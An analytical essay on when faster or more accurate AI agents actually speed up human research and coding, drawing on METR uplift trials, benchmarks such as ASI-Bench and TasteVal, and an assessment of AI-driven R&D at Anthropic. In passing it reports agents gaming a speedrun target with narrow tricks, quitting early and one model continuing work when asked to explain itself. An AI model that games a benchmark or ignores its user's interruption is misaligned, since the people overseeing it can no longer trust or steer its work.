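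Now suppose the job is a change to the training code, and each check takes 14 minutes instead of two. With everything else the same, the fast model takes 37.5 minutes and the slow one 30. Each failure now wastes so much of the researcher's time that a higher success rate is worth the wait. The two models are equal when

c = (p₁W₂ − p₂W₁)/(p₂ − p₁)

where 1 is the fast model and 2 the slow one. Here that is eight minutes. The faster model is better for work that a person can check at a glance, and the slower one for work that takes a long time to check.

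The same formula gives a rough idea of which effort setting to use. If we treat GPT-6 Astra's index scores as success rates, medium effort beats low once each check takes more than about 14 minutes, and max beats medium only once each check takes more than two hours. The index isn't a success rate, so the exact figures mean little, but the highest setting is seldom the best choice for a person who waits for each response.

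OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a small coding model built for quick rounds. It writes more than 1,000 tokens a second so that people can interrupt and redirect it as it works. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, it scores 58.4%, compared with 77.3% for the larger GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. If the small model took one minute per round and the large one six, the small model would be better whenever a check took less than about 14 minutes. But it doesn't run tests unless the user asks, so the person has more to check, which weakens its advantage.

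The calculation also assumes that another round always has a chance of working. A clear correction can raise that chance, but if a bug is beyond the weaker model's ability, no number of rounds will fix it.

### Paying for the same model at higher speed

Companies also charge extra for faster responses of the same quality. Anthropic offers a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster, and recommends it for rapid iteration and live debugging but not for long autonomous tasks. It costs twice the standard price for Fable 5.2. The first version, for Claude Opus 4.6, cost up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI's *Fast mode* makes GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster, also for double the price. Anthropic's mode speeds up the model's writing but, according to the company's developer guide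 *快速模式*, doesn't shorten the delay before the first token, so very short replies gain the least.

O'Shei's figures for Fable 5.2 allow a rough estimate of when fast mode is worth buying. A task on the index cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes. With fast mode at full speed, it would take 18 minutes and cost about $53, so each hour of waiting saved would cost about $59. Paying that is reasonable when an expensive engineer would otherwise sit idle, but mostly wasteful when the engineer is busy with something else.

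### Background jobs

Some agents now work for so long that nobody would wait for them. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on a problem for days. In *Vibe Check*, a review of Fable 5.1, Parrott and Shipper (2026) suggest giving it a slide deck to build and coming back in an hour or two. Shipper ran it in the background on coding tasks while doing day-to-day work in OpenAI's Codex.

The person no longer loses time by watching, but has to remember what they asked for, and why, when the result arrives. They also find mistakes later. If an agent measures error on the wrong split of the data, a researcher working in short turns may notice within minutes. In a two-hour background job, the same mistake can delay the correct result by two hours, even if it takes little of the researcher's attention. Cerebras (2026) also says long runs can leave developers feeling out of the loop, though it makes the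 fast chips that OpenAI's small model runs on. Interrupting doesn't always help. One of Parrott and Shipper's colleagues found that Fable 5.1, at a high effort setting, sometimes carried on working when asked what it was doing.

Speed still matters for background work when there is a deadline. Suppose each attempt at a job has a 50% chance of success and checking is quick. In an eight-hour day, an agent that takes two hours per attempt can try four times and has a 94% chance of finishing, while one that takes four hours can try twice and has a 75% chance.

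### Parallel agents and the cost of switching

A person who runs several agents at once can review one agent's work while waiting for another. Suppose an agent takes 45 minutes to do each job, and the person needs 12 minutes to brief the agent and review its work. Switching from another job takes the person three more minutes. With four agents, the person spends 15 minutes on each in turn, so every agent has 45 minutes to work before the person returns to it. The table compares this with using one agent and waiting, and shows what happens if the agents become 2.5 times faster.

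| Way of working | Jobs per hour, 45-minute agents | Jobs per hour, 18-minute agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, person waits | 1.05 | 2 |
| Several agents, 3 minutes to switch | 4 | 4 |
| Several agents, 8 minutes to switch | 3 | 3 |

Faster agents nearly double the output of the person who waits but do not increase the output of the person who is already fully occupied. The second person would need only three agents instead of four, which might be easier to keep track of.

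Parallel work can also reverse the result of the plot example. If the researcher can do other work during the slow model's ten-minute runs, each wait takes up only the three minutes spent switching tasks. The researcher's expected time on the slow model drops from 15 minutes to 6.25, less than the fast model's 7.5. The more easily people can do other work while they wait, the more sense it makes to choose the model with the higher success rate.

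How easily they can do so is uncertain, because there is little direct evidence on how much effort it takes to switch between agents. The closest evidence comes from code completion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, cites research showing that switching between writing familiar code and exploring unfamiliar options takes extra mental effort, and that developers often respond by accepting suggestions and checking them later. Moving between four unrelated projects is probably harder. Most of the METR staff in the session analysis ran far fewer than four agents at once, and METR found in its second trial that overlapping jobs are hard to time.

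Switching may also make reviews worse. Suppose the agents get 30% of jobs wrong and each missed error takes five hours to fix. If switching among four projects makes the person miss an extra tenth of the wrong results, the average time per job rises by nine minutes, from 15 to 24. Output then falls from four jobs an hour to 2.5, not much better than using one fast agent and waiting for it.

OpenAI plans to combine the two approaches, with one model that responds quickly to the person while sub-agents do longer work in the background. The person would then follow a single conversation, which could make switching easier. Eliminating the three minutes spent switching would raise output in the example from four jobs an hour to five. Any further gain would require shortening the 12 minutes of briefing and review.

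## What people contribute over long tasks

Briefing and review also let a person change how a project goes, which the worked model leaves out because it counts them only as lost time. An agent might fail a week-long task because it chose a poor method, kept working on an idea that could not succeed, or stopped too early. An autonomous test records a failure in each case, even if ten minutes of a researcher's attention would have prevented it. For example, one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents settled on a method after five hours, and a researcher who checked in on the second day could have told it to try something else.

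If agents do most steps well and people make the few decisions that agents would get wrong, autonomous test scores understate how useful agents are on long tasks. This holds only if people make those decisions better than the agents would, and quickly enough that using the agents still saves time.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps in a row, and each step has a chance e of a mistake that spoils the final result. If the mistakes are independent, the agent's chance of finishing without one is

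(1 − e)ⁿ

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 scientific research tasks took more than 2,600 turns and 35 hours of running time, an average of roughly 40 turns and 35 minutes per task. At that pace, a run of about six hours would take 400 turns. If each turn is a step, an agent with a 1% error rate per turn would finish 67% of the 40-step tasks but only 1.8% of the 400-step ones.

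Now suppose a person reviews the work after every 40 steps, and the agent redoes any stretch in which the person finds a mistake. If q is the chance that the agent gets a stretch right and d is the share of faulty stretches that the person catches, the chance that an accepted stretch is sound is

q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

With q = 0.67 and d = 0.8, this is 0.91. The chance of ten sound stretches in a row then rises from 1.8% to 39%. The person does about 14 reviews, including repeats, which take a little over two hours at ten minutes each.

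| Error rate per step | 40 steps alone | 400 steps alone | 400 steps with ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 0.03% | 11% |
| 1% | 67% | 1.8% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 13% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 67% | 92% |

The checkpoints add 11 points for the least reliable agent in the table, 51 for the agent with a 0.5% error rate, and 25 for the most reliable one. So on a task of fixed length, a person's checks can become more valuable as agents improve, then less valuable as they improve further.

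Real agents also catch many of their own mistakes. An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of steps but fixes 90% of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and finishes 67% of the 400-step tasks without human checks. With the person's checks but no self-correction, it would finish 39%.

The calculation also assumes that redoing a stretch gives the agent a fresh chance. If the agent has chosen a method that can't work, it will fail the same way each time. The person then has to recognise that the method is at fault and suggest another, which takes more expertise than spotting a mistake.

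### How much guidance helps

ASI-Bench tests how much agents depend on advice about method. It has 60 tasks across 11 scientific fields, and each task comes in four versions with the same goal, data and scoring. In a task about a system that changes over time, for example, the fullest version gives the governing equation, its numerical form and the steps for solving it. The next gives only the type of equation and suitable numerical approaches. The third leaves the agent to work out both from the data, and the fourth adds irrelevant information.

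The table gives average scores out of 100 across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, along with the scores of the best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" setting in Codex.

| What the agent receives | Average score | Best agent | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 | 38 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 | 50 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 | 46 |
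| Goal, data and distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 | 45 |

Agents' average score fell by 24.3 points, nearly half, when they had to choose the method and work out the procedure themselves. Removing the detailed procedure while still naming the method accounted for 21.8 of those points, and having to choose the method accounted for the other 2.5. The best agent did slightly better when it chose the method itself, though the difference is within the normal variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with turning a method into a working procedure.

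These results cast some doubt on the idea that a few well-placed decisions from a person can rescue a long task. Naming a method takes a minute, but it barely raised the score. It also slowed the work, perhaps because agents had to follow a set direction while still working out the details. Writing out a full procedure helped a great deal, but someone who can do that has already done much of the science. The test doesn't count that person's time, so we can't tell from it whether the guidance would be worth the effort. The task writers also had a reference solution, which a researcher exploring a new question would not have.

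The agent gets all the guidance at the start, so the scores also don't measure what a person could add by noticing a dead end halfway through. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) has a version of these tasks in which the agent can consult a simulated researcher while it works. But this researcher has only the method-level advice, so this version may miss most of what a real researcher could contribute.

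The comparison dates from August, before the current leading models came out. Even then, the best agent given only the goal and data scored slightly higher than the average agent given the full procedure.

### Dividing a budget between people and agents

People and agents can also contribute to a long project at different stages. METR (2026) proposes comparing how much progress they make for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it would make as much progress as a person. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person makes more on larger ones.

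METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two contributors and an AI judge's estimates to calculate that each further 1% reduction takes around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six models work alone, starting from a March 2026 record and spending up to $10,000 each over five days.

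GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a person could gain 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if the same gain cost $10,000, it would rise to $14,400.

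The agents needed help with judgment. They often said they were finished before they had tried very hard, so METR's scaffold pushed them to continue. The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the two best models' ideas could be merged, but that these provided only 50–60% of the speedup. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the data loading, but rejected tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target, and described much of the rest as "fiddling with knobs".

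METR also sketched a hypothetical curve for people working with agents, which rises above the curves for people alone and agents alone. It has no data behind it, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more, while a person gains 1% for every $2,500. With $10,000 to spend:

- the agent alone gains 1%
- the person alone gains 4%
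- the agent followed by the person gains 1 + 9,500/2,500 = 4.8%

The person and the agent achieve more together than either would alone, even without collaborating, but only if someone notices when the agent has stopped finding improvements. If the agent runs until it has spent $5,000, the total gain is 3%, less than the person would have achieved alone. METR acknowledges that a person with an agent can do worse than a person alone, as happened in its early-2025 trial.

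Both contributors to the speedrun said most of their time went into ideas that failed, and one said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." An agent that quickly tests and rules out bad ideas might therefore save them more time than one that writes code faster.

METR has since studied people working with agents in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared people using different models, so it doesn't show how much the people added to what Fable 5 could have done alone.

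### When a person and an AI do better together

Complementarity depends on two conditions. The person's errors must differ from the AI's, and the person must know when to step in.

Suppose a researcher and an agent would each be right about 70 of 100 decisions. If they get the same 30 wrong, combining their answers can't help. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on nine, so a team that always knew which answer to trust would get 91 right. They would both be right on 49 decisions and disagree on the other 42. A researcher who picks between the two answers at random gets 21 of those 42 right, for a total of 70, which is no better than working alone. Picking correctly 80% of the time raises the total to about 83.

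Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with very different results for two of them:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If errors were independent in both tasks, people would have settled disagreements with the AI correctly about 86% of the time for birds but only 60% for hotel reviews, where always siding with the AI would have been right 69% of the time.

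Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared the performance of each combination of person and AI with that of the better of the two working alone. The differences are given in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Group of results | Effect of combining |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
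| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

On average, using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, would have been better than combining them. The exceptions were creative tasks and tasks where the person was better than the AI to begin with. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

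The human-AI combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. This may be the more relevant comparison for someone who has to do the work and answer for it.

These findings apply only loosely to current agents. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and about 85% of the results involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Someone directing an agent on a week-long project is mostly creating something, and the person and the agent can divide the work instead of both judging the same cases. Only three experiments assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few results the gain could easily be due to chance. The analysis also left out any task that a person or an AI could do only with the other's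 help.

The results for tasks where the AI was better alone are more worrying, because agents are now better than people at many more tasks. A researcher who overrules a strong agent on every choice may well make the work worse. They can still improve the work when the agent is better at the task as a whole, but only by taking over decisions they make better than the agent does.

### From written code to released software

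Even when a person's contribution is valuable, their limited time can hold the work back. Demirer and colleagues studied this in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and their AI use. In its summary of the paper, MIT Sloan divides the work into six stages, from writing lines of code to releasing a finished product.

Code completion tools raised commits by 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Press summaries of the study give different figures. Pipeline Mag reports larger increases in commits and projects but the same 30% for releases, while Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

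Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, stages where human work limits the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a firm would increase its ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%, because extra AI work is of little use without people to direct and finish it. For comparison, the elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, since a spare left shoe can't replace a missing right one, and very high for two brands of the same fuel.

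A standard formula shows what this implies for output:

Y = [½ · A^r + ½ · H^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

Y is output, A is AI effort, H is human effort and s is the elasticity. When s is 0.25, r is −3. The equal weights of one half are an assumption for illustration. The table shows how much output rises if human effort stays the same.

| Elasticity | Twice the AI effort | Ten times the AI effort |
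|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% |
| Perfect substitutes | 50% | 450% |

With an elasticity of 0.25, no amount of AI effort could raise output by more than 26%. Once AI is plentiful, output depends almost entirely on how much human effort is available. A better agent would then help mainly by reducing the human effort each release needs.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, however. Going by these figures, each release now contains about twice as many commits as before, and a team that releases software once a month may be putting more into each version. But Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, with no increase in total use. This suggests that much of the extra software isn't reaching more users, possibly because people have limited time to use apps.

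The elasticity describes how developers worked with the tools they had, and it could change. If agents become good enough to take over more of the reviewing, testing and release work, they will be able to replace more human effort and the elasticity should rise.

### Whether people will keep these roles

How long people remain necessary depends partly on research judgment, often called research taste. It includes choosing a question, designing experiments and deciding what the results mean. Agents have improved much faster at some of these than at others.

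*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and learn from the results. The model proposes each experiment and a fixed coding agent carries it out, so the model's coding ability matters less. The test has eight AI research tasks, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and their best attempt on each task is the baseline.

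Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

People still did some things better. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and it rarely abandoned an idea partway through. But agents might not need a person for this. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 spend more time thinking between experiments, it often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping. It became 1.38 times as efficient,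 though this could be due to chance.

Models did worse on four tasks when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the baseline to 0.54, though the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this harder version. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 AI submissions they classified or in the experts' submissions.

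TasteVal gives the model a question to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, also tested how well models choose the question. In their test, SnyderBench, 19 models proposed studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which.

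The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the leading models from 2026 beat Snyder on design. Most still did worse than Snyder on whether the study would teach anything important. The comparison was hard for the models because it set every usable proposal against some of the most successful papers of Snyder's long career.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. Six models read research published up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what each field published in 2026. The models often found the same broad directions as people but seldom the same concrete approaches. This comparison could give a proposal a low score for being original, but *IdeaTaste* reports that proposals unlike the human work tended to be weaker rather than good ideas that people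 had missed. The two tests cover different fields and measure different things, so it isn't yet clear whether people will contribute more to the question or to the method.

People may also contribute variety. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas covered a much narrower range than human ones. If many labs ask the same few models what to study, they may pursue similar projects, even if each proposal looks good by itself.

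Models also had trouble picking the better of two proposals. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers compared proposals written by an AI. Fable 5 agreed with their preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most other models did little better than chance. But *TASTE* includes only pairs where the researchers, after discussion, were confident that one proposal was clearly better. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

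Judgments like these are hard to train as well as to test. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and math because a program can check the answers. The value of a new research direction, however, may take years to become clear. This is a reason to expect that people will keep choosing the questions for longer than they keep designing the experiments.

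SnyderBench's human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so Hall and Myers doubt that there is a fixed standard for AI to meet. They suggest that people may value a question partly because another person chose it. If so, better models might never clearly win on this measure, even if they were doing nearly all of the research.

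## Trials of work with and without AI

Testing whether an agent that does well alone also helps people requires comparing their work with and without it. METR has done this twice with software developers, and Nadgir and colleagues have done it with people checking published research. METR has also surveyed technical workers and assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but neither study had a comparison group. The results range from a slowdown to a threefold speedup, partly because the studies measured different things.

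### The slowdown of early 2025

METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, so each developer worked both with and without it. The developers recorded their time.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. METR puts their average overestimate at 40 percentage points, which means they thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time.

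Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of the period, had a time horizon of about an hour. Working alone on 18 issues from the trial, it passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. For that score, the naive formula from the worked model gives an uplift of 1.6, almost twice what METR measured. The developers' knowledge of their own projects probably explains much of the gap, since they had little time to save on each task and high standards for the result. The models are too old for the trial to be good evidence about AI today, but it shows that an agent can pass a fair share of tests on people's own tasks while tools of the same generation slow those people down.

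### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published these results in February, expressed as the change in time when developers could use AI:

| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
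| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Agents had become much better at working alone by then. *Understanding AI* gives a horizon of three hours for GPT-5, released as the trial began. Its figures imply about six hours for GPT-5.2, released in December.

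METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were often missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

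A trial that leaves out a few tasks can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, an uplift of 3. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures an uplift of 1.1.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If those tasks were unusually slow, leaving them out made unaided work look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. The finished work sometimes differed in quality, documentation or testing depending on whether AI was allowed. That could bias the result in either direction, since completion times don't reflect the benefit of extra tests or the harm of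 careless code.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers, and the selection effects do mostly bias the estimates downward. But METR's belief that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before rests partly on conversations with participants, and the original trial showed how wrong developers can be about how much AI helps them. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

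METR could assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, so that they would have no reason to hold back particular tasks. But even fewer people would agree to take part if they might lose AI for the whole study, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone fixed tasks, as it did in its November 2026 pilot, but every participant in that pilot had AI, so it didn't measure the gain over working without it.

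### Reproducing published results

Nadgir and colleagues used fixed tasks and included people working without AI. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, using the papers' code and data. All five co-authored the study and had master's degrees in data science. They had also helped choose the papers, but none of them worked on a paper they had seen during selection.

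There were 50 sessions of up to three hours each, half with an agent and half without. Each paper had at least one session of each kind, done by different people. The assisted evaluators used GPT-5.4 in Codex at its extra-high reasoning setting. The others could search the web but couldn't use generative AI.

Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, a statistically significant difference. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work once the evaluator had started it. In the others, evaluators mostly made small suggestions or answered questions, though one had to redirect the agent after major errors. Another agent wasted a lot of time on the wrong approach before it stopped, as its prompt required, and proposed one that worked.

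The same model at the same setting solved 38 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 (97.4%). It also solved all 19 tasks in a companion test that Nadgir and colleagues built mostly from physics, engineering and economics papers. People working with the model were roughly twice as fast, whereas the naive formula gives a 39-fold speedup for a 97.4% success rate.

The gap is probably this large because the trial timed whole sessions, including the time when the agent or the paper's code was running and the evaluator had nothing to do. The trial's papers may also have been harder than the benchmark's, since nobody had confirmed that all of them could be reproduced. But the agent needed no help in three quarters of the sessions, so it can't have failed often enough to explain a gap this large.

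Suppose checking a paper takes two hours by hand, 40 minutes of which is spent running its code. A session 2.11 times shorter lasts 57 minutes. The code still takes 40 minutes to run, so the agent has cut the remaining work from 80 minutes to 17, almost a fivefold gain. If the evaluator spends only ten minutes starting the agent and checking the result, and does other work in between, the uplift in the evaluator's own time is 12. The study doesn't report that time, so the uplift could be much higher than 2.11 for someone who doesn't wait.

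The three-hour limit also makes the gain look smaller than it was. Five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the limit, and no assisted session did. Those five count as three hours each, however long the work would have taken. The effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that the 2.11 is a ratio of geometric means. If each of the five would have taken six hours, the average unaided time would rise by a factor of 2^(5/25), or 1.15, and the estimate would rise to about 2.4. If each would have taken 12 hours, it would be about 2.8. Some of the five evaluators might never have finished without the agent, so its benefit to them would be getting a result at all.

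The agent was most useful for practical obstacles. Evaluators said it helped set up the software in all 25 sessions and run the code in 23. When the agent and an unaided person hit the same kind of obstacle on the same paper, they recovered equally well in 22 of 39 cases. The agent recovered more fully in 11 and the person in six.

People face these obstacles mostly when a project is new to them. The evaluators had never worked with the papers' code, while METR's developers already had their projects installed and running. When an autonomous test takes its human times from outsiders, as METR's does, those people are in the same position as the evaluators. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent will help a newcomer than that it will help the person who wrote the code. The agents in the CORE-Bench trial were also about a year newer than those in METR's first trial, so familiarity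 can't explain the whole difference between 0.84 and 2.11.

The trial has other weaknesses. Nadgir and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers, so they couldn't check whether the faster sessions were also less accurate. The evaluators knew when they had an agent, and as co-authors they may have had expectations about the outcome. The machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may have been unusually well documented, and the selected results were estimated to take less than 45 minutes of computing. A person who reproduces a paper by hand also learns how its code works, which session time doesn't measure.

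### What technical workers report

A survey can cover far more people than a trial, and participants don't have to give up AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. About half regularly used Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of around 12 hours, came out as the survey began.

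One question asked how long people's recent tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. Three other questions asked about the value of their work. One, for example, asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. On one of them, people put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

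The sample is not representative. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. METR examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

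METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have known about the gap between perceived and measured speed and adjusted for it, which would make their answers the most accurate. But they could also have adjusted too far, or do work that AI helps with less.

The early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both estimates and experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Its developers estimated their uplift at about 1.25 when it was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their threefold gain in speed would be twofold, and their uplift in value would be between 0.9 and 1.3. This correction is crude, because people may have learned to judge AI better since then. Still, an error as large as the trial's would change how the survey should be interpreted.

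### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a whole company's output. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

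The main published measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

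A faster pace could have causes other than AI, such as Anthropic using more computing power. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and other changes would account for the rest.

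That estimate is a judgment from interviews and internal records, since METR had no similar company working without AI to compare with. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part, though readers can't check whether it does.

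Using this result to judge autonomous tests is also somewhat circular. The trials start with a model's test scores and measure whether people using the model work faster, whereas the Anthropic result treats improvement in test scores as the researchers' output. If benchmarks overstate how useful newer models are, they also overstate how much more Anthropic's researchers are achieving.

Even if the pace of progress has exactly doubled, researchers' uplift could be well above 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better methods. If the growth in computing power hasn't sped up, better methods must be arriving more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps two to three times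 as fast. Finding those methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

M = L^½ · K^½

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers need four to nine times as much effective labor to find better methods two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the labor estimate to about ten times because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

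This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Self-reports were too high in METR's first trial, and the calculation depends heavily on its exponents. A 2.5-fold increase in M requires a 6.3-fold increase in labor if the exponent on labor is ½, but a 3.7-fold increase if it is 0.7.

Kwa (2026) estimates researchers' uplift from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this can't mean eight times as much research, but Kwa calculates that it implies an uplift above 2 under every standard economic model considered. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because agents' patches are much longer than people's.

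### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Even perfectly accurate studies could disagree about uplift, because people with AI do different work. METR distinguishes three measures, which Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define as follows:

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

Here t₀ is how long a task takes without AI and t₁ is how long it takes with AI. In a typical day, a person does the task x₀ times before they have AI and x₁ times once they have it. Σ sums over the person's tasks, and u is the value of the day's work.

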